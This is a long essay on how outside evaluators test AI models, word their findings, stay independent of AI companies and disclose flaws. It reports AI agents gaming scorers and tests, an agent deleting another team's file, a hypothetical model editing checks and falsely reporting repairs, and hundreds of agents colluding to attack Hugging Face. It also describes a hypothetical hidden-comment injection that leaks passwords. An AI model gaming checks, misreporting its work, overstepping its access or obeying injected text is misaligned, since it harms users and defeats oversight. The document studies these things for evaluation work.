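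Evaluators can sometimes see the problem in a model's written reasoning. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform after learning that high scores might block its release or lead to training that removed its abilities. According to OpenAI, the model answered almost every question correctly, but 52% of its reasoning records showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none in the comparison runs. By reporting both results, Apollo let readers see why the good behaviour was weak evidence. Finding no such signs would not have shown that the model was unaware of the test, because, as the International Network points out, a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

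When a model does not do something in tests, there is no accepted method for concluding that it will not do it at all. The International Network left tests of models' tendencies out of its guidance, and OpenAI left them out of its playbook. Tests that closely resemble real work, records of real use and studies of a model's internal workings can each make such a conclusion more plausible. Until the methods improve, an outside evaluator should probably say "we did not observe this" and describe the test conditions.

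### Two scores for the same model

In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the interactive puzzles of ARC-AGI-3 with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and 70.3% with the standard setup. The ARC Prize Foundation verified the perfect score, according to results quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). noze's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a similar gap for the earlier GPT-6 Astra, between the 99.9% that OpenAI stated and the 63% from the people who run the test.

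OpenAI's playbook offers a good way to read such pairs of scores. To show what a model can do, evaluators should give it the best setup that a capable user could reasonably build. To compare models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same, and use either one setup or a fixed set chosen beforehand. The 100% therefore supports the claim that GPT-6.2 Astra can get full marks on these puzzles with suitable software around it. The 70.3% is the figure to compare with other models' scores on the standard setup. Comparing Astra's 100% with a rival's standard score would partly measure OpenAI's software.

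The lower score also shows how easily a claim that a model can't do something can be wrong. An evaluator with only the standard setup might have concluded that the model couldn't gain the remaining 30 points, when a different scaffold was enough for it to do so.

A perfect score can overstate a model's ability too. noze reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, but 39% on a benchmark rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. Its training data may have included some of the old flaws. If so, the 100% shows that the model can exploit known flaws, but the 39% better indicates how well it would exploit new ones.

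### What Gray Swan's tracker supports

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public ranking of how often AI agents cheat. It scores each of 20 models by the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Scores ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios take place in 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using.

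The difference between the top and the bottom of the table is too large to be chance. As a rough check, if the runs within each scenario were so alike that the 25 scenarios carried only as much information as 25 independent runs, the Wilson interval for Gemini 3.8 Flash would be about 43% to 79%, and the upper limit for GPT-6.2 Astra would be about 15%. The design supports the claim that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats far more than GPT-6.2 Astra in scenarios like these.

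The results give much less support to the order of models with similar scores. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, and Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%, just outside that interval. Neon's score is also uncertain, so the difference between them could be small or fairly large. Since both models faced the same 25 scenarios, the best comparison would take the difference between their scores in each scenario and calculate an interval for the average difference. Gray Swan publishes its data for each model and environment, so outsiders can do at least part of this work.

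Very low scores also depend on very few events. A model would average 0.8% if it cheated in a fifth of its runs of one scenario and never in the other 24. Faisal writes that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in "0.8% of scenarios", which can't be right, because one scenario out of 25 is 4%. A score this low could also come from grading errors. If the grader wrongly flagged 1% of honest runs, a model that never cheated would score about 1%.

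Other scenarios could produce different scores. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 tie at 4.1% in Gray Swan's ranking, but in an unfinished benchmark that peralice helped build, Opus 5.5 cheated in about 30% of runs and Fable 5.2 in about 10%. Both results may be correct for their tasks. Fable 5.2 also behaves differently when it is told about a test, which is another reason not to treat its 4.1% as a fixed trait.

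Gray Swan describes the tasks as ordinary, and the headline of *Google Gemini 3.8 Flash triche dans les tâches quotidiennes* translates as "Google Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats in everyday tasks." The tasks may well resemble everyday ones, but Gray Swan's researchers wrote them, and a score of 62.8% does not mean that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats customers in most of their sessions. Gray Swan keeps the test items private, which protects the test but prevents outsiders from judging the resemblance.

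The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, extends the finding to situations with higher stakes. There is some reason for concern, since Faisal mentions research by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously. But a model might take either more or less care when more depends on the result. To find out, Gray Swan would have to vary the stakes and keep everything else in the scenario the same.

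### Choosing the words

When Bellingcat's investigators graded an air strike in Yemen as "likely", or wrote that evidence from Ukraine "strongly suggests" something, they were saying how sure they were that a particular event had happened. An evaluator needs such words for claims that something happened, for instance if she has a transcript but can't be certain which model wrote it.

When she reports a rate, she has to say how often the model does something and how sure she is of that figure. "Heron 3 may edit checks" confuses the two, because it could mean that the model sometimes does or that she isn't sure it ever has. "Heron 3 probably edits checks in 5% to 15% of attempts" states each separately. The Yemen investigators defined each of their grades, and an evaluator who uses words like "rarely" or "often" should likewise define them with numbers.

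Suppose the researcher who tested Heron 3 drafts this sentence: "Heron 3 sabotages its users' code and lies about it." The test had no users, only 40 small programs of her own. "Sabotages" and "lies" describe intentions, and her transcripts show actions. The present tense suggests that the model always does this, when it did so in 14 of 120 attempts. Treating those attempts as independent gives an interval of about 7% to 19%, but she ran each program three times. If the correlation between attempts at the same program is 0.3, the 120 attempts carry the information of 75, and the interval widens to about 6% to 21%. She could write instead:

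> In 14 of 120 attempts on 12 October 2026, Heron 3 disobeyed its instructions by editing an automatic check and then reported that it had repaired the program. The test covered 40 small programs, three attempts each, with one scaffold and the normal safeguards on. Under these conditions the rate is probably between 6% and 21%. The test does not show how often this happens in ordinary programming work, or why the model did it.

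If she needs a headline, "Heron 3 edited checks against instructions in 14 of 120 tests" is short enough.

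## Staying independent of the company under test

Even when an evaluator words her finding carefully, readers may ask whether she had a reason to go easy or hard on the company. Her independence depends on four things: who pays for the work, who grants access, who controls the text, and who chooses the questions. Evaluators are often independent in some of these respects but not others. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it needs their permission to examine unreleased models. A researcher with an ordinary paid account can publish what she likes, but she has to pay the company she is testing to use its model.

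### Bellingcat's grants

Bellingcat has accepted grants from the National Endowment for Democracy, a foundation that gets nearly all its money from the US Congress. It has also received European Union money and joined the Open Information Partnership, a network that the British Foreign Office funded to counter disinformation. Russian officials and the American website The Grayzone have cited such links as evidence that Bellingcat serves Western governments.

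The critics' best argument is that an organisation's funding could make its work misleading as a whole even if every report is accurate. One that depends on Western grants may come to study Russian missiles and leave Western air strikes alone. Nobody has to order this, because the staff can guess which projects will get more money.

Bellingcat replies that it takes no money directly from national governments and that its funders have no say over what it investigates or publishes. The Endowment is legally a private body, so its grants fit this rule, though critics are unlikely to be satisfied by that distinction. A better answer is that Bellingcat has also published findings that were awkward for Western governments. In 2017 it helped show that an American air strike had hit a mosque complex near the Syrian village of al-Jinah. The Yemen project examined strikes by a coalition that Britain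 and the United States had armed. Bellingcat also points out that it publishes its working, which people can check without trusting it or its funders.

Investigators can defend a single claim well against suspicion about their funding by publishing their evidence and reasoning. Readers could check whether the billboard in the Luhansk video showed the address that Russia's Ministry of Defence had cited, whoever paid for the search. This defence is weaker when readers can't see the material. Bellingcat identified the Skripal suspects partly from leaked databases, so readers had to take more on trust and had more reason to ask about its backers.

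Investigators also can't answer a complaint about their choice of cases by publishing the working behind each report. Suppose each side in a war bombs five hospitals, and an investigator looks into four bombings by one side and one by the other. All five of her reports are correct, but a reader who counts them would blame one side for 80% of the attacks. She can address this only by publishing how she picks cases and which ones she dropped. An AI evaluator who tests only one company's models has the same problem, even if her transcripts are good.

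### OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, released the benchmark FrontierMath in November 2024. It had hundreds of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program could check, and the models of the time solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its unreleased model o3 had scored about 25%. In a revised version of its paper, posted the same day, Epoch thanked OpenAI for its support. OpenAI's funding attracted little attention until January 2025, when a user of the forum LessWrong pointed it out and wrote that many of the mathematicians who supplied problems had not known about it.

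Epoch then explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had most of the solutions. The contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the arrangement until around the time of the o3 announcement. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, called the lack of openness a mistake and wrote that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train models on the problems.

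None of this shows that OpenAI cheated. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, thought the score was genuine, but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it before running its own test. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 got about 10% on Epoch's test. The gap is poor evidence of training on the answers, because the released model wasn't the same as the earlier one, and OpenAI might have used a better scaffold, more computing power or a different selection of problems in December. Still, readers would probably have been more cautious about the 25% if they had known in December that OpenAI owned the test.

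To address this, Epoch withheld the solutions to about 50 problems from OpenAI. Suppose a model solves 30% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI has, and 14 of the 50 hidden ones, or 28%. Chance easily explains that difference. But if it solves only 5 of the 50, and they are no harder than the rest, chance is an unlikely explanation, because a model with a true success rate of 30% would do that badly less than once in a thousand tries. A hidden set therefore gives outsiders a way to detect a funder's advantage. It doesn't help with a contract that keeps the funding secret, which Epoch could have dealt with only before signing.

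### An outside audit of Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranked models by popular vote. A visitor typed a question, read answers from two unnamed models and picked the better answer. The site turned millions of these votes into scores. Its operators, a group from the University of California, Berkeley, that became the company LMArena, had considerable influence because companies advertised their places in the ranking.

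In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues examined about two million of these contests, involving 243 models, from January 2024 to April 2025. They combined data the operators had released with contests they ran themselves as visitors, asking the unnamed models who had made them. They found that Meta had tested 27 private variants in the months before it released its Llama 4 models. The site's rules let a company test several variants and publish only one score.

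Testing many variants can raise a score by luck. If 27 variants are equally good and each measured score is typically off by 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. The researchers saw this kind of noise when they submitted two identical copies of one model and got scores of 1,052 and 1,069.

They also found that the votes, which companies can use for training, were unevenly shared. They estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. To test whether the data helped, they trained a model on mixtures containing different amounts of Arena data. Its win rate on a related automatic test was 23.5% with no Arena data and 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the mixture.

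LMArena replied that it had made its policy on private testing public in 2024 and that any company could submit more models. It published a score only for the model that a company released, so nobody could advertise the best private result. It disputed several of the counts and objected that the training experiment had used an AI judge, whereas the Arena used human voters. It also rejected the assumption that the variants were equally good, since a company that picks the best of 27 may be picking a model that really is better.

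The last objection is fair, and new votes after release should gradually remove whatever part of a score was luck. But testing 27 variants still gives a company 27 chances, rather than one, to find a model that Arena voters like. The reply about human voters also limits what the experiment can show. Arena data helped on a similar test and probably helps on the Arena too, but we don't know by how much.

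Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models competed in the ranking, so they too had an interest in the outcome. Their readers knew this from the start, whereas the mathematicians who wrote FrontierMath problems did not at first know about the conflict of interest in their project. LMArena could also dispute particular numbers because the researchers had published their methods. The researchers relied partly on data from the operators, but they didn't need the operators' approval to run contests as visitors or to publish.

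### The conditions evaluators ask for

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, drew up AEF-1, a voluntary standard that sets minimum conditions for an outside test's independence, access and transparency. METR, Transluce and SecureBio adopted it early. An open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), followed on 18 September, with more than 100 signatories who included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. It lists five conditions for embedded evaluators:

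1. Evaluators are independent. AI companies don't own or govern them or do other significant business with them, and no payment depends on the findings. Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest.
2. Companies embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators publish their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board. A company may redact only for a limited time and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' data, privacy, security or public safety.
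4. Companies don't retaliate over unwelcome findings or reasonable methods, and funding continues in spite of them.
5. Evaluators have the access of highly privileged employees who do similar work, including private conversations with staff.

The exception for intellectual property could be wide. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites a person with knowledge of past dealings, who said that what companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. Anthropic and OpenAI had both publicly promised evaluators editorial freedom in September, but two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies had also sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded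 at one company from working at another at the same time. The second measure would protect secrets but make it harder for one evaluator to compare companies.

Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture on the same day as the letter, which immediately tested the letter's rule about money. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) reports that each firm expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up embedded evaluation. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, and in 2025 it had set up a joint business group with Anthropic to sell work based on Claude. This looks like the "other significant commercial business" that the letter warns against. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody had settled how to fund independent evaluation, and *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that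 Anthropic thought pooled or government money would be better. Accenture's findings may be sound, but readers should know that a harsh one could lose Accenture business elsewhere.

METR relies on donations, plus a small contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from frontier AI companies and refuses donations from their employees, but it uses large amounts of free access to the companies' models. It also competes with them for staff. Its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

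Financial auditing is one model for a more settled system, though companies pay their auditors there too. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes regular outside audits of AI companies' safety and security practices, with four levels of assurance to show readers how thorough an audit was. The levels would range from limited outside tests, like those companies already commission, to audits strong enough for governments to rely on in an international treaty. Such a scale would help with the common problem that "independently tested" can describe a week of prompting or months of work inside the company.

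### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

In August 2026 Anthropic could still veto some of METR's work. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could have stopped publication or removed any part of the review. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its comments. That is reassuring about this review, but reviewers who know a company can block their work may soften it without being asked.

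Under the October terms, Anthropic can require redactions but can no longer veto a report. It gave six METR employees equipment, workspace and access close to that of its own risk team, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. It also set conditions on who may do this work, including that they hold no equity in the company. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish.

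OpenAI's November agreements are more varied. The terms quoted by Mowshowitz and in the participants' announcements can be compared with Anthropic's:

| Arrangement | What the evaluators examine | What they publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks across the company, starting with how far AI speeds up its research | Risk assessments, with no company veto. Anthropic can require redactions, and METR can disclose them |
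| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice. Six people, four months | Two reports, including the questions Apollo could not assess |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a later test of its monitoring planned | Its own conclusions, subject to redaction |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Part of the programme's first phase, on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use | Its own conclusions, subject to redaction |
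| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models, to help monitor and debug training | Some lessons as the work proceeds, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

OpenAI chose the training run that METR will examine, and METR chooses what to look for within it. If METR finds no problems in that run, it will have learned little about the others. Goodfire is the furthest from being an independent evaluator. Mowshowitz mentions a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its freedom, but the offer also shows that billions of dollars may one day depend on its good relations with OpenAI.

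OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask evaluators to delay publication. In Apollo's case, it may redact even the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because the conclusion is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its findings. A delay can do as much damage as a redaction if it lasts past a release that the finding should have influenced, so the evaluators asked in their letter for a time limit on the redaction process.

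Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it some other way. Suppose an engineer mentions over lunch that a monitoring system was off for two weeks in September. Apollo could look for the gap in the system's logs and publish what it finds. If Apollo doesn't have the logs, it must ask OpenAI to attest to the engineer's remark. OpenAI may decline, and Apollo may tell readers that it did and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule guards against misunderstandings and gossip, but it also gives the company control over the kind of evidence that embedded evaluators are uniquely placed to collect.

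Mowshowitz praised OpenAI's choice of partners but argued that the programme fell short of the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman had pledged in September. Transluce was free to make the same criticism of its own access. That freedom matters because readers can't otherwise tell a deep examination from a shallow one.

METR's first assessments under the new Anthropic terms show both what inside access adds and how much a company can still keep from readers. In the public version of a report, Anthropic said in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in the private version, Anthropic put its best estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. Only someone with both versions could have noticed the difference. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97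 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the company had plausibly crossed its own early warning threshold. METR (2026) had also disagreed with Anthropic earlier in the year, when it found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR expected the company to revise the public version.

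Anthropic said it redacted parts of METR's assessment of the speed-up because the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, had argued in September that nobody can develop safety standards from "opaque judgment". A redacted report gives the public a useful second opinion, but not enough evidence to form their own.

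### An inquiry into OpenAI from its own files

In July 2026, some models that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, to examine what the models had done. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), was published on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own account.

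The inquiry found that about 1,200 agents, all meant to work alone, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a software store. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the automatic scorer. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scorer worked. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) notes that people had previously believed only one or two agents were responsible. The inquiry therefore made the incident look far worse, even though every file it used came from OpenAI.

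Files supplied by the company under investigation may be incomplete. The investigators first worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. That search would miss agents that had helped in other ways. After the investigators described this gap in a draft, OpenAI gave them a second set, which overlapped with the first, of 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the message board.

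They then checked the new set against the board by picking 100 messages at random and searching the transcripts for the action that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their files had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. If OpenAI had left out agents who wrote a tenth of the messages, the chance of a random hundred containing none of theirs would be 0.9¹⁰⁰, about 3 in 100,000. An investigator can use the same check on any company that hands over two kinds of record, as long as the company didn't trim both to match. In this case, Hugging Face had also published its own timeline of the intrusion, which OpenAI did not control.

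Some gaps remained. The investigators couldn't question the main model, an unreleased prototype, because OpenAI had shut it down and blocked access to it. They had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to ask for each set of data. More than 7% of the transcripts contained commands that the agents had faked, though only in small, obvious trials. OpenAI attested that it had removed nothing from the transcripts, and the investigators saw no sign that it had.

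The transcripts were far too long for the three investigators to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent in the transcripts used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change under a harmless description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators noticed no lies from Sol but said they might have missed them. An evaluator in this position should check at least a sample of the analysis with another company's model, if the company under test allows the data to be shared.

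METR was open about its terms with OpenAI. It took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to the company's models. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including what the agents did, how they reasoned, and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI had asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the company's planned fixes, and the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope. The report is therefore strong evidence about what the agents did, but not about how well OpenAI had guarded against it. Forlini (2026) wrote in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI still had things to disclose.

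OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public. It allowed only thirty direct quotations from the models' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in METR's private draft, so the investigators paraphrased others and labeled the paraphrases. They also changed emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented. In a footnote, they admitted worrying that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and said this had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stood by their conclusions. Few evaluators admit to this pressure, although anyone who needs a company's permission for the next investigation must feel it.

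### Inside access and outside work

The Hugging Face attack is also the best argument for working inside companies. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that carried out most of it was a research prototype that the company never meant to release, so no customer could have tested it. The Decoder reported that METR's study of four companies' internal models found 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. An outsider who tests only released products would learn about such incidents late or not at all.

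Working inside a company also lets evaluators ask better questions. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes examining the company's own incidents to learn whether training has removed bad behaviour or only the visible signs of it. Nobody can tell which from a finished model, because both kinds of training may produce the same good behaviour in a test.

Staying outside the company prevents it from ending the work by withdrawing an invitation. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute. If a government-backed institute can lose access to a model, so can a small nonprofit. A researcher who tests the released version as a customer doesn't need an invitation, although the company may ban her account. If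 the model's weights are open, she can run it without an account. She can also publish everything she saw. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, stressed repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise alongside access.

The choice between embedded and outside evaluation should depend on the claim. Claims about training, internal use or a company's monitoring need inside evidence, and a redacted report by competent people is much better than the company's word alone. For claims about how a released model behaves, outside tests are usually better, because others can repeat them and nobody needs to trust the evaluator's judgement of hidden files. Outsiders can also check some of what insiders conclude. If an embedded team reports that a safeguard works, people with ordinary accounts can try to break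 it after release. The AI Evaluator Forum letter similarly calls embedded evaluation a complement to broader outside access.

### A disclosure statement

Suppose the researcher who tested Heron 3 gets an invitation to test Heron 4 before its release, and brings a colleague. Their report could include this statement:

> The Larch Foundation paid for this work with a $60,000 grant. Heron's developer gave us no money, but it gave us model access worth about $20,000. One of us owned shares in a rival company until March 2026. The developer let us use Heron 4 for 15 working days, and it could have ended our access at any time. We could send prompts and read the model's full reasoning. We asked for records of how the company's staff had used the model, but the developer refused. We chose the questions, with two exceptions. The developer asked us to test the model in Spanish, which we did, and it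 ruled out any test of its monitoring system, so we don't know whether that system would catch the behaviour we describe. The developer read this report ten days before publication. It could remove confidential information but could not reject the report or change our conclusions. It removed two passages. One contained the main evidence for our third finding, so readers can't check that finding. The developer also suggested eleven wording changes. We accepted four, which we list in the appendix. We would like to test the next version too, and we will need the developer's permission to do so.

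The amounts are useful because $400,000 of free access creates a different obligation than $500 does. Readers can see from the refused request where to look next, and the last sentence discloses an interest that wouldn't appear in a list of payments.

Before they start, the researchers should get the developer's written agreement that they can publish such a statement. Epoch signed a contract that kept its funder secret, while METR had OpenAI agree at the outset that METR could describe the main terms of its work. If Heron's developer refuses, the researchers can turn down the invitation, wait for the release and test the model as customers.

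## Deciding what to disclose, to whom and when

A researcher who is free to publish a finding still has to decide whether it is ready, who should hear about it first, and how much detail to give. If she publishes too soon, she may accuse the wrong company or give attackers a working method, but while she waits, people go on using the model without knowing what is wrong with it.

### Trying to break the finding

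Before naming a person, company or model, a researcher should list what else could have produced the same evidence and test each possibility, which the accusers in Boston and Sydney did not do.

The finding that Heron 3 edited automatic checks against its instructions could have other explanations. The scaffold might have changed the files, so the evaluator runs it with a dummy program in place of the model. Another model might have answered, so she looks at the model version that came with each reply. Heron 3 might have misread the instruction, so she rewords it and repeats some of the attempts.

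Then she asks someone who did not build the argument to look for flaws in it. He should read the transcripts before her summary, because her explanation could influence his. Suppose he considers a possibility she missed, that a faulty check might leave no honest way to pass. He repairs the programs by hand and finds one whose check rejects every correct repair. That program accounts for 3 of the 14 cases. Heron 3 still disobeyed and reported a repair in those 3, so all 14 cases still count. But for the claim that it cheats when an honest solution exists, she has only 11 cases in 117 attempts, or about 9%. She should report both counts.

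A finding about a model rarely needs a person's name. A researcher's files may still contain names, such as an engineer's in a file history or a customer's in a real session, and she should replace them with roles. Model outputs can also expose people. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind discussed attacks that make a model reveal personal information from its training data. Publishing that information would expose the people it describes a second time. If someone's conduct is part of the finding, the researcher needs separate evidence about that person and should give them a chance to answer it.

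### Letting the company answer

Journalists call this chance the right of reply. Before publishing, they tell the subject what they intend to report, and they include the gist of the answer. (In some countries the phrase also means a legal right to a rebuttal after publication.) Asking for a reply is partly about fairness, but it also catches mistakes, because the company may know about an outage or a bug that explains the result. It may also supply missing evidence, as OpenAI did during the Hugging Face inquiry.

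Heron's developer needs the exact claims, the test dates and settings, enough transcripts to check the claims, and a deadline. Ten days is probably enough for a finding like this one. The researcher should say at the start that she will correct factual errors, report the company's response, and publish on the stated date even if the company doesn't respond. If the company shows her that a claim may be wrong, she should postpone publication until she has checked it. If it only calls the report misleading, she can quote that and publish. Embedded evaluators may have less freedom, because some have accepted a company's right to redact.

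A company that doesn't reply to a report may still have acted on it. CERT/CC's *Somebody Stops Replying* describes a flaw in the game Minecraft that Ammar Askar made public in 2015. The game's developer, Mojang, had twice ignored his requests for news, so Askar assumed it had not attempted a fix. Mojang had tried one but had not tested it against Askar's example, which still crashed the server. Askar later conceded that it would probably have been wise to give Mojang a final warning.

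### Coordinated disclosure in software security

A ten-day right of reply is too short for a finding that attackers could use, because the company also needs time to protect people. For these cases, software researchers developed coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately, the company confirms it and prepares a fix, and the finder publishes by an agreed date. If they can't manage this alone, they can ask a coordinator for help. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has done this work since 1988.

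The deadline prevents the company from using the private period to block publication. Under CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the center publishes 45 days after the first report whether or not a fix exists, though it may move the date in unusual cases. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* suggests giving more time to a company that cooperates and has a reasonable explanation for the delay, but says nobody has to wait indefinitely for one that is making no progress.

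These periods are getting shorter. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, currently publishes flaws 90 days after reporting them. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced that this period will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. Anthropic also allows 90 days for flaws it finds in other people's software. From January 2027, it will allow 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, according to *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). Both organisations say AI has made it more likely that somebody else will find the same flaw.

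How well secrecy protects users depends on how likely somebody else is to find the flaw. If the chance is 0.1% a day, there is about a 9% chance that somebody finds it within 90 days, and secrecy protects users fairly well. If the chance is 1% a day, it is about 26% within 30 days and 60% within 90, and secrecy protects them poorly.

The companies that receive Project Zero's reports objected to shortening the disclosure period suddenly. They said that attackers could learn about flaws that companies were still fixing, that companies might neglect worse flaws that had no deadline, and that some might miss the new deadline so badly that they stopped trying to meet it. Silvanovich gives these objections as reasons for shortening the period in steps.

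### What changes when the flaw is in a model

Suppose the researcher now finds something more dangerous. When a code file contains a certain hidden comment, Heron 3 copies the user's passwords into a public log. The comment also works on Plover 2, a fictional model from another company.

She has at least two companies to tell, and perhaps many more. Bommasani and colleagues note that attacks on one language model often work on others, and that a flaw in a model can affect products other firms have built on it. But each additional recipient makes a leak more likely, so CERT/CC recommends keeping the flaw secret for less time when many companies are involved.

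The flaw may also have no complete fix. A programmer can often correct the faulty lines in ordinary software, but this flaw lies in how the model responds to text. Heron's developer could block the exact comment, and a reworded one might still work. The researcher should therefore prepare, say, 50 rewordings and count how many work before and after the fix. She can then publish both counts without having to decide whether the company has "fixed" the flaw. Project Zero has moved in this direction with ordinary software. It will still track fixes, but the publication date will no longer depend on whether a flaw counts as fixed, partly because settling that question took so much negotiation.

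The developer of a closed model can fix it for all customers at once. If the weights are public, people may keep using the old copy for years, so waiting for everyone to update before disclosing a flaw makes little sense.

Finding somewhere to report the flaw can be the hardest part. Only OpenAI and Anthropic, among frontier developers, had any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) as of August 2026, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). For jailbreaks related to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, the route was a reward programme with a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's terms covered even flaws it had already resolved. A researcher who signs one of these agreements may lose the right to publish or to warn other companies, so she should read the terms before sending anything.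 Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 has no such agreement. Participants can publish once they have coordinated the timing, and can tell other affected companies.

Google had argued that jailbreaks need long-term work and don't suit disclosure programmes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. They also say that in October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI a report with redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply.

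### What goes into an AI flaw report

FLARE-AI, the reporting system that Longpre and colleagues released in 2026, lets a researcher write one report for several recipients. It builds on their 2025 proposal, which followed a 2024 workshop. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, participants called for standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes for AI, and better ways to share information about flaws.

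Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing systems and found forms with anywhere from 7 to 53 fields. Their own has six required fields and up to 30 in all. It opens with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the third stops the report and directs the person to the proper authorities, because even possessing such evidence can be a crime. For the hidden comment, the answers are no, yes and no, and the main entries might be:

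| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reporter (required) | An identifier; contact details are optional |
| System (required) | Heron 3 and Plover 2, with versions |
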